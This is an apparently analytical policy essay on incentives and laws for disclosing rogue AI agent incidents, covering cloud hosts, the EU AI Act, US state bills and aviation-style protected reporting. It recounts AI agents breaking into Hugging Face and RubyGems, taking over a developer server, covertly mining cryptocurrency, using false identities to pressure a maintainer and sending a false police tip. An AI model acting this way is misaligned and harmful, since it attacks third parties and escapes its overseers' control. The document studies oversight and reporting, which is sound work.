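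Modal's account resembles Oracle's insistence that nobody had breached its main cloud, but it is more believable. Bubna confirmed the incident and said what had gone wrong, and no leaked data contradicts him. If he is right, the incident happened because a Modal customer had left its own system open to outsiders.

His statement leaves unclear when Modal learned of the intrusion, from whom, and whether it had checked its other customers. The attack ended on 13 July, and Modal's first known public comment came 15 days later, in answer to a reporter. Modal may not have noticed the intrusion, or it may have dealt with the customer privately and seen no reason to say more. It apparently didn't volunteer the story, though speaking about it seems to have done the company little harm.

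Other companies may have faced the same decision. OpenAI's update of 28 July counted four accounts on four services in the Hugging Face attack.

### Threat reports

Cloud companies and developers are much more forthcoming about strangers who misuse their services. They publish threat reports describing hackers' methods and their own responses. In such cases S may be negative, meaning the company gains by disclosing. A company in that position will publish no matter how small the chance of exposure.

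Google's report of November 2026 is typical. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises the report, which describes criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the companies' expense. One reseller of stolen access offered an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. A hacker supplying it made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. The report is useful to defenders, and it also advertises Mandiant, the security consultancy that Google owns and that handled several of the cases.

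These thefts are discovered partly because an innocent customer gets an enormous bill. The reseller announced several outages, probably because victims had noticed the break-ins and cancelled the keys. If an agent pays for its own servers, nobody has a reason to complain about the bill, so hosts would have to find the agent some other way.

Microsoft has gone as far as suing people who used customers' stolen keys to make its Azure OpenAI service produce harmful images. It publicised the lawsuit in early 2025 and later named four of the defendants. Anthropic's best-known report, from November 2025, concerns a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group convinced Claude that it was doing defensive security tests and used it to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, banned the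 accounts, and notified victims and the authorities.

Claude was following instructions in that campaign, so its actions were not rogue AI activity. Anthropic's report was still embarrassing, because it admitted that the company's safeguards had failed to stop a large espionage operation. But the attacker was a foreign government, and Anthropic could argue that defenders needed Claude's abilities as much as attackers did. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for anyone to check its account.

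In the Storm-0558 affair, Microsoft named the Chinese hackers within 25 days but left its mistaken account of its own failure uncorrected for 188 days. Google admitted what Gemini had done after seven weeks and a reporter's inquiry, in the same autumn that it published its research on criminals. Anthropic, by contrast, took about two months to publish GTG-1002, which it had detected in mid-September 2025, but six days to publish its own models' break-ins in July 2026. Investigating foreign spies may take longer, so speed is an imperfect test of willingness to disclose.

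A rogue agent on a rented server could make the host look good or bad. If the host's own team caught it within three days, and another company had built the model, the host could present the case as a success in its next threat report. If the host had collected rent from the agent for six months, disclosure would cause a scandal. Hosts would therefore publish their quick catches and keep quiet about the slow ones, and anyone who judged the industry by its threat reports would think it far more vigilant than it is. A host also has to consider that publicizing even a quick catch would show other customers how closely it watches them.

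### When the host owns part of the developer

A host has more to gain from silence if it has invested in the company that the agent came from. The largest cloud companies have all put money into AI developers, which then spend much of it renting the investors' servers. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, a stake worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by then. Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court filings that *The New York Times* obtained. These stakes have probably changed since.

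Suppose Microsoft's abuse team found an OpenAI model running where it shouldn't, and a public report would cut OpenAI's value by 0.5%. On the October 2025 figures, Microsoft's stake would lose about $675 million, hundreds of times the $1 million cost of reporting in the worked case. Microsoft would therefore have to decide whether to publish a report that would reduce the value of its own investment. Its $250 billion contract with OpenAI gives it another reason not to embarrass its customer.

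The investment also has advantages for safety. Microsoft would know whom to call at OpenAI, and would want the problem fixed before it became a disaster that destroyed its stake. So a host that owns part of a developer will probably tell the developer promptly, but not the victims, the public or rival developers.

A host with no stake in the developer might be glad to expose it, especially if the host competes with the developer's investors. But fewer and fewer hosts are in that position. Microsoft also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Google develops its own models, invests in Anthropic and rents out servers. A company with money in several developers has reason to fear any incident that frightens customers away from AI in general.

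No public evidence shows that a host has suppressed a report to protect an investment. A host could still give people less reason to suspect this by committing in advance to notify victims within a fixed time, whoever the tenant is, and by letting its abuse team send those notices without asking the executives who manage the investment.

### Has any host reported an agent that pays its own way?

The nearest known case is ROME, an experimental agent from a laboratory associated with the Chinese retailer Alibaba. During training, without being asked, it opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address and used its training processors to mine cryptocurrency. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, the cloud service's firewall detected a burst of violations and alerted the researchers, who described the incident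 in a paper at the end of December 2025.

The host's monitoring detected the mining without anyone reading the agent's reasoning, because mining has a recognisable pattern of network traffic. But the tenant, not the host, told the public. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quotes the researchers' admission that the mining had created "clear legal and reputational exposure". They published anyway, probably because the episode supported their argument for the safety training they were describing. The host and tenant also belonged to the same corporate family, so we can't tell from this case what Alibaba Cloud would have done about a stranger's agent.

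ROME had an owner, and there is no sign that it spent money on servers. No host appears to have publicly reported an agent that had no owner or that rented machines with its own funds. This could be because there have been no such agents, or because hosts have found some and quietly closed their accounts. A host could also have removed one without knowing it, because its abuse team would have seen a false name, a cryptocurrency payment and suspicious traffic, and would have recorded the case as fraud.

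## Reporting duties with an uncertain trigger: the EU AI Act and US state laws

A host that removes a rogue agent usually has no legal duty to report it. Developers of the most powerful models have had reporting duties in the EU since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. But these duties cover only incidents above a certain severity, and the developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. A developer that decides in good faith that an incident doesn't qualify can leave it unreported and believe that it has obeyed the law.

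### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Under the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

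Hacking isn't on that list, but it does appear in the voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the Code's deadlines for a first report.

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyber-attacks and the copying of model weights to outsiders | 5 days |
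| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The first report must cover the harm, the victims and the chain of events, but only as far as the provider knows them. A signatory therefore can't justify missing a deadline by saying it is still investigating, which was OpenAI's reason for telling Australia late about the Medicare breach.

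### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack, because nobody was hurt and no property was seriously damaged. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding.

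The EU AI Act also exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the attack outside the reporting duty. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, but that it is unclear what this means when a model escapes a supposedly closed test. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe.

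That last fact makes the exemption a weak defence for OpenAI in this case. The defence would be stronger if every model involved were unreleased, and regulators know least about unreleased models. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect models that developers use internally to be more capable than public ones in most cases, and sometimes to have fewer safeguards.

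Two things may explain why OpenAI reported an incident it may not have had to report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points to a statement in the Code that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. OpenAI had also announced its part in the attack a day after discovering it, so a report to Brussels probably added little to S, the harm to the company from disclosing.

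### The RubyGems incident

OpenAI made a different choice about RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. On 11 September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploitation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report from OpenAI (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

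By the time Euractiv published this on 18 September, the researchers' account had been public for a week, so not filing no longer kept the incident secret. OpenAI more likely considered the incident too minor, which would be a fair reading of the Act if its version of events is right. But failing to confirm an attempted break-in does not rule it out. A reporting duty that depends on the company's own classification is least useful when the facts are disputed, because that is when a regulator most needs to see the evidence.

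News accounts disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and Hennis both write that the Commission confirmed in early September that it had received a report. Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both accounts seem to come from the same remarks by a Commission spokesman, and one may have misunderstood which incident he meant.

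### Is the EU formally investigating?

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only ask for cooperation, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that the office relied mainly on informal talks with companies and planned to use its formal powers where the talks were not enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the European Commission documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays this from Euronews without having verified it. The first round of requests, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates to 29 August, went to several leading developers and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release.

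On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions to journalists in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said the companies had filed incident reports but Brussels still lacked an overall picture. She added that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

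The claim that the EU has opened an investigation seems to come from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which reported in October that the EU was "investigating" both companies. Fischer and Presta cite that article when they write that the AI Office "opened an investigation". But Mondaq describes information requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. When journalists asked Virkkunen what might come next, she said that the first actions are always information requests and that the EU can also start investigations. She probably would not have said this if an investigation were already open.

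The AI Office was therefore investigating in the everyday sense, but it had probably not opened formal proceedings by early November. No further step appears to have become public by the end of November.

Even so, the November questions may reveal more incidents than the reporting duty does. A company can honestly classify an event as less than serious and never report it. But if the AI Office asks how many incidents there were, and defines "incident" broadly enough to cover such events, a complete answer would include them, and the company risks a fine if its answer to a binding request is incomplete or misleading. The questions can't uncover incidents that the company failed to notice.

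### The definition three US states share

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the state laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The other two states will allow 72 hours. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

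Arnold and Llerena explain that the laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No known rogue-agent incident has come close to the upper end of that range.

The fourth category requires no injury, but several conditions have to hold at once. Arnold and Llerena apply them to the Hugging Face attack:

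- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** The agents did bypass restrictions, but OpenAI could argue that they were simply using every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.** OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
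- **The incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to satisfy. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, and most improvements in AI models increase what an agent could do.

A company's lawyers can have honest doubts about every condition, and the doubts multiply. If they put the chances that the three conditions are met at 60%, 80% and 20%, and treat them as independent, the chance that the company owes a report is

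0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 10%.

The first condition also leaves out agents that deceive someone other than the developer. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, for example, an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, and Claude sent its false murder tip to the police.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company may have to investigate before it can tell whether an incident is reportable, even though reports are meant to give the authorities information they lack. They would rather base the duty on signs that are easier to see early, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking ability or a failed safeguard. The company could send a short notice first and a full report after dealing with the incident.

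A broader duty would probably bring in many trivial reports, as the SEC's rule did in early 2024. The extra work seems worthwhile if a report takes an engineer an hour, but less so if a committee of lawyers has to review every one. Existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so the reports are quick to write, but officials would learn little from them about a serious incident.

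### What the maximum fines change

A company that doubts it has a duty to report will discount the fine for not reporting. Let F be the fine and q the chance that an authority would decide that the company owed a report. Let K₀ be the extra harm from exposed silence apart from any fine. The total extra harm K is then K₀ + qF, and withholding is cheaper than disclosing when

p < S/(S + K₀ + qF),

where p is the chance that somebody exposes the incident.

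The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost this developer $100 million (S), that K₀ is $50 million and that p is 30%. The table assumes that the authority imposes the maximum fine.

| Maximum fine | Chance that a report was owed (q) | Expected cost of withholding | Cheaper course |
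|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | $45 million | Withhold |
| California, $1 million | 100% | $45.3 million | Withhold |
| New York, $3 million | 100% | $45.9 million | Withhold |
| EU, $600 million | 100% | $225 million | Disclose |
| EU, $600 million | 50% | $135 million | Disclose |
| EU, $600 million | 10% | $63 million | Withhold |

The state fines make almost no difference to a company of this size, even when it clearly has to report. The state laws may still have some effect, because many managers obey a clear law whatever the penalty, and being caught breaking one probably raises K₀. The EU fine is large enough to change the decision only if the company thinks there is at least a 31% chance that it has to report.

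A clearer definition can therefore have as much effect as a much larger fine, and it is probably easier to pass in a parliament. For this company, raising q from 10% to 50% has the same effect as raising the maximum fine from $600 million to $3 billion.

These figures make the EU rule look stronger than it may be, since a regulator may well impose much less than the maximum fine for a first offence. If the fine were $60 million, withholding a report would cost the company less than filing one, even if the duty to report clearly applied. A report can also lead the AI Office to discover that the company neglected other duties, such as securing its models, which carry the same maximum fine. That risk raises S and so discourages reporting.

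### More questions for companies that volunteer

Arnold and Llerena warned in July that as long as reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Consistent with that prediction, the AI Office sent its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had published the most about their agents' misbehaviour, although Virkkunen said she knew of incidents at other companies too.

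The evidence is weaker than it looks because those two companies also seem to have had the worst known incidents, so a regulator might have picked them even if it ignored who had been candid. But a rival deciding whether to disclose sees only that the companies that disclosed got the extra questions, and may raise its own estimate of S.

The AI Office could largely avoid this by sending the same questions to every large developer. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for looking for problems. Anonymous, combined reports would suit general lessons about how agents escape, but they would work poorly for a break-in with an identifiable victim, because officials would need to know whose agent did it.

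### Duties that reward looking less

A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company has a reason to assess risks carelessly or not at all if it has to report only what its risk assessment finds and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment.

The same is true of searching old records. OpenAI's review of its agents' past tests reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day. Suppose a 30-day review costs $15 million and uncovers five incidents that each cost $10 million to disclose. Searching would then cost the company $65 million, while not searching would cost nothing unless somebody else found the incidents.

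The state definition also creates a temptation to underreport, because it excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. A developer could state in every test plan that the test may provoke deceptive behaviour, then argue that nothing its agents do during the tests is reportable. A court might reject this argument, but only after the reporting deadline had passed.

The EU Code partly deals with the problem by requiring companies to monitor their models after release. Hennis notes that the Code's list of possible methods includes watching public forums, which might have revealed the agents' messages on the German wiki. But companies can choose other methods. They must also consider near misses when they reassess a model's risks, though they don't have to report each one separately. The AI Office may therefore hear about a near miss only if it is connected to a serious incident.

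Regular reports would help, because a company would have to file one whether or not it had found anything. A regulator could then ask a company that keeps reporting zero incidents how hard it had looked for them. METR has argued that regular reports also remove the pressure to rush an assessment before a model's release.

### The White House demand

On 9 October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure. Its demand avoided these problems of definition because it set no threshold of harm or deception.

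The demand probably has no legal force by itself, because a White House task force can't impose a duty on private companies without authority from an act of Congress. Federal agencies also usually have to consult the public before they make binding rules.

Companies may obey anyway, because the federal government is a large customer and the FTC is already investigating several of them. Knowingly lying to federal officials about something that matters to their work is also a crime, so a company that gives the force a false answer takes a much greater legal risk than one that never contacts it.

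How strongly this pressure affects companies depends on politics, which makes it unpredictable. A company can't tell in advance which incidents officials will later think it should have disclosed, or whether they will treat a favoured company more leniently.

### Two bills in Congress

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order them to slow down or shut off a system. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

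But a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The Hugging Face attack, which came just before the bill, began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it. The bill probably wouldn't cover the break-ins during Irregular's tests either.

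If daily fines apply to late reports, they give a company a strong reason to report in the first few weeks but make it more expensive to report later. If the invented developer were 180 days late, it could owe $360 million in fines. Coming forward would then cost it $460 million, while staying silent would cost about $153 million on average at a 30% chance of exposure, before counting further days of fines. The bill would work better if the department could waive most of the fine for a company that comes forward before anyone exposes it.

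As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a different version that would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. No new bill text had followed a week later.

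Overriding the current state definition would do little harm in itself, because hardly any incident meets it. Preventing states from improving it would do more. If Congress wrote a federal duty with an equally narrow trigger and barred stricter state rules, only Congress could broaden it. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

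## Aviation's protected reports and their use for AI incidents

Reporting duties work mainly by penalizing people who fail to report, but US aviation also rewards those who do. Since 1976, pilots who report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) have usually been able to avoid penalties for them. Several proposals for reporting AI incidents borrow this protection.

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

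On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the flight for its approach while it was still far from the runway. The crew took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was too low to clear the high ground ahead.

About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines, according to NASA slides (2021).

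OpenAI had about as much warning before its agents got into Hugging Face, but the leaders of its incident response didn't understand what some staff had seen in late May. A channel between companies would have helped only if those staff had used it.

### How the aviation system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up its own reporting programme in 1975. But pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA knows a lot about aviation and cannot punish pilots. The FAA still pays for the system and grants the protection.

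A pilot writes their name and phone number on a separate strip of the report form. A NASA analyst reads the report and may call the pilot with questions. NASA then stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It removes identifying details from the pilot's account before adding it to the public *ASRS Database Online*. If the report describes an urgent hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

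FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports as evidence for a penalty. The FAA may still learn of the mistake another way, for example from a controller. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported the mistake within ten days and it was neither deliberate nor criminal, according to JDA Solutions' *These are the times for all good pilots*. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, mistakes that show the pilot is incompetent, or pilots the FAA has found in violation of its rules in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

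The waiver is a form of insurance, so its value depends on how likely the FAA is to learn of the mistake. Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000 in lost pay. If there is a 5% chance that the FAA learns of the mistake, filing a report saves the pilot $1,000 on average for half an hour's work. If the chance is 0.1%, it saves $20. Pilots therefore have the strongest personal reason to report mistakes that a controller probably noticed. Some will report other mistakes too, because they want to warn colleagues and filing takes little time.

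### What two million reports can show

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* states that ASRS received an average of about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, and more than two million in total. The monthly average reached about 11,000 in the first half of 2025, according to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). Part of the growth comes from airlines' own reporting programmes, which now forward many reports to NASA.

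By mid-2016, NASA had issued more than 6,200 alerts from about 1.37 million reports, roughly one for every 220 (NASA, 2016). The other reports still have some use, because researchers can search them for patterns. In the early 1990s, for example, NASA researchers found that pilots confused 10,000 and 11,000 feet more often than any other pair of altitudes. A single airline would have struggled to spot this in its own records.

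ASRS has probably made flying safer, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. Fatal airline accidents became much rarer after 1976. But the FAA also responded to the TWA crash by requiring airliners to carry alarms that warn pilots of high ground, and these arrived at almost the same time as ASRS. Pilot training, radar and engines also improved.

The reports also can't measure how often something happens, because pilots choose whether to file them and NASA doesn't verify them. Even the finding about the two altitudes may partly reflect how often controllers assign them. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often treat the database as statistically valid when it isn't.

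Trends in report numbers are just as ambiguous. Monthly reports to a separate programme run by ACSF, a safety foundation for charter operators, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF suggests that winter weather, better safety and lower participation could all have contributed. If reports to an AI scheme doubled in a year, officials couldn't tell whether more agents had escaped or more companies had started to trust the scheme.

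### Protection in US cyber law

Congress has passed two laws that protect companies when they share information about cyber-attacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers voluntary sharing. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires reports to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and protects the companies that submit them.

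| | 2015 Act | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| What companies share | Technical signs of a threat, such as a hacker's method | Substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 |
| Protection from lawsuits | Nobody can sue over the sharing itself | Nobody can sue over the filing, and courts can't admit the report as evidence |
| Protection from regulators | They can't use the information to penalise lawful activities | They can't base enforcement solely on the report |
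| Public access | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests |
| Status in November 2026 | In force until 11 December | The duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect |

Neither law is a dependable basis for AI reports. The 2015 Act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it, and it has since depended on temporary extensions. Information that a company shares while the Act is in force stays protected afterwards, but the company can't count on the same protection for what it shares next year. CISA proposed its rule under CIRCIA in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026.

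A bigger problem for AI developers is that both laws protect the report but not the conduct it describes. This suits a company attacked by hackers, because its main worry is trouble from the report itself. A developer whose agent broke into a hospital would still face a lawsuit over the break-in. Under CIRCIA, the hospital's lawyers couldn't put the report before a jury, but they could demand the logs the developer used to write it.

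The laws also cover only some kinds of rogue AI activity. An agent's method of breaking into a server would count as a sign of a threat under the 2015 Act, but a false tip it sent to the police probably wouldn't. CIRCIA has the same gap as the SEC's rule. It covers incidents that the reporting company has "experienced", so the victim, not the developer, is normally responsible for reporting.

### From pilots to companies

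A pilot who discloses an incident mainly risks a penalty from the FAA. The FAA can remove most of the risk by waiving that penalty, and NASA removes much of the rest by keeping the pilot's name secret. An AI developer also has to worry about customers, investors and victims, whose reactions a regulator can't control. Protecting individual engineers instead would be difficult because they have no licence that a regulator could let them keep, and they usually fear their employer most.

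Another FAA programme, under which airlines disclose their own violations, may be a better model for companies. The FAA normally doesn't fine an airline that reports an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation at once and fixes the cause. An AI developer under the same conditions would lose this protection if the regulator first learned of an incident from the press, so it would have a reason to report early.

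That programme also shows how protection can shelter negligence. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 planes, which had made nearly 60,000 flights while the checks were overdue. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, and the airline flew the planes on another 1,451 flights before it finished the checks. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million and settled for $7.5 million.

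The FAA should have grounded the planes on the day it received the disclosure. An AI reporting scheme could likewise require a company to pause the affected tests in return for protection. This would make reporting more burdensome, so some companies would not report. The condition still seems worthwhile when the same fault could let another agent escape the next day.

### When is an agent's escape inadvertent?

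Aviation's protection covers only inadvertent mistakes, so the same rule would exclude some AI incidents. In 1982 the Ninth Circuit considered the case of an airline captain who landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming. The judges compared someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee with someone who puts the cup on the edge of a table. The second person doesn't want the coffee to spill but has chosen to take the risk, so the spill isn't inadvertent.

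By that standard, OpenAI could probably have claimed protection for what its staff saw in late May if it had reported within ten days, by about 5 June. Its claim for the attack on Hugging Face would have been much weaker, because OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests after finding that agents had taken over one of its servers. The attack also harmed an outsider, so a scheme modelled on aviation might exclude it as an accident.

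This limit is sensible because it would have given OpenAI a good reason to report the early warning while preserving Hugging Face's right to sue. But a company might hesitate to report if it couldn't tell whether an incident was inadvertent, much as the unclear state definitions leave companies unsure whether they must report.

The five-year condition would need to change. It makes sense for one pilot, but a developer running thousands of agents could lose its protection after a single incident. Regulators could instead refuse protection when a developer lets the same fault cause a second escape. The developer would then have to fix the faults it reported, and could still report new ones safely.

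The EU's aviation Regulation 376/2014 sets up mandatory and voluntary reporting schemes, requires officials to remove names, and protects people who report from punishment unless they acted wilfully or showed severe disregard for an obvious risk. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, cites the regulation and suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants. The AI Office could also adopt this approach for the most capable models.

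### Four developers are easy to identify

Removing a pilot's name from a report protects the pilot's identity because thousands of other pilots could have made the same mistake. But only four developers account for the roughly 30 rogue-agent cases that TechRadar counted between July and October 2026. A reader who knew nothing else about an anonymous report would have a 25% chance of guessing the right company, and a description of an unusual test or tool would often identify it.

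*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends avoiding free-text accounts and using categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. If "enough" means at least five, 30 reports can fill no more than six categories, which is too few to distinguish, for example, the many ways an agent can get past a network filter. The 106,087 reports that NASA received in 2023 could fill more than 21,000 categories, so NASA can publish far more detail and still hide who reported.

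Anonymised, combined reports, which Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI favour, would therefore do little to hide a developer's identity from experts. They could still reduce S by making it harder for a plaintiff to link a sentence in a report to a particular break-in. Arnold and Llerena also want clear confidentiality rules, and they want officials to share the information with agencies that can act on it, though some state laws restrict that sharing.

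Anonymity should work better for compute providers, because there are many more of them and quite a few could have rented a server to the same agent. A provider could report an agent's payment details and habits through a neutral body without becoming known as the company that hosted it.

### The federal channel and other proposals

The US government began inviting companies to share information about AI incidents in October 2026. According to National Law Review, NIST, CISA and the NSA ask companies in their guidance to meet any legal reporting duties first. Companies can then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to an AI centre at NIST and another at the NSA. The agencies want an explanation of why an AI agent acted as it did, not only a description of the systems it entered.

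Like NASA, NIST has technical expertise and doesn't fine companies. But the guidance has no equivalent of the FAA's rule against using reports for penalties, and it doesn't mention legal privilege. National Law Review advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. That is reasonable advice, but it makes companies less likely to give NIST the explanation it wants.

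The 2015 Act might not help either. When a company shares information with the government, the Act generally protects it from lawsuits only if the information goes through a system run by the Department of Homeland Security, but the October guidance directs AI reports to centres at NIST and the NSA. Congress could fix this by extending the protection to reports sent to those two centres.

Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force separately put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of deciding how developers should report breaches and other incidents. A company considering a confidential report to NIST would want to know whether NIST could pass it to the force, which has taken a much sterner tone than NIST.

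Researchers have proposed several kinds of protection:

- GovAI, a think tank, recommends in its paper on improving frontier AI incident reporting regimes that governments collect near-misses and find ways to encourage early, candid reports, according to Hoefer.
- IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* introduces a 2024 paper led by Noam Kolt. It proposes protecting developers from some liability for what they report and giving different recipients different amounts of detail.
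- *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near-misses.

Near-misses are the best place to start protecting AI incident reports because, by definition, no control incident has happened yet, so protection takes little away from victims. They also resemble what United's pilots knew in 1974. Yet *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no instrument in those jurisdictions that made near-miss reporting a binding duty. It also found that India's AI guidelines separate reports to a national incident database from the threat of penalties.

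Developers can also warn one another directly. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to their models and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how they use the agreement in practice. The agreement existed well before the summer of 2026, but Anthropic began searching its old test records only after OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July. If OpenAI sent a private warning in May or June, Anthropic either didn't receive it or didn't search its records in response.

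### The ROOT CAUSE Act

The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill from Texas Republican Morgan Luttrell, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. ExecutiveGov reports that the board would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. It couldn't regulate companies, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. It would open a case only if a majority of its members voted to, using published criteria.

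The board would partly replace the Cyber Safety Review Board, which revealed that Microsoft had left its explanation uncorrected. The government later dismissed the review board's members. Four Democratic senators had asked for that board's return, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. Luttrell's bill also has a Democratic co-sponsor, Ritchie Torres of New York.

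US law similarly stops people who sue over a plane crash from using the official investigators' conclusions as evidence, though they can still use the underlying facts. This kind of protection lets investigators say plainly what went wrong without deciding a lawsuit, and lets companies help them at somewhat less risk. But after an AI incident, a victim's lawyers could still ask the developer for its logs.

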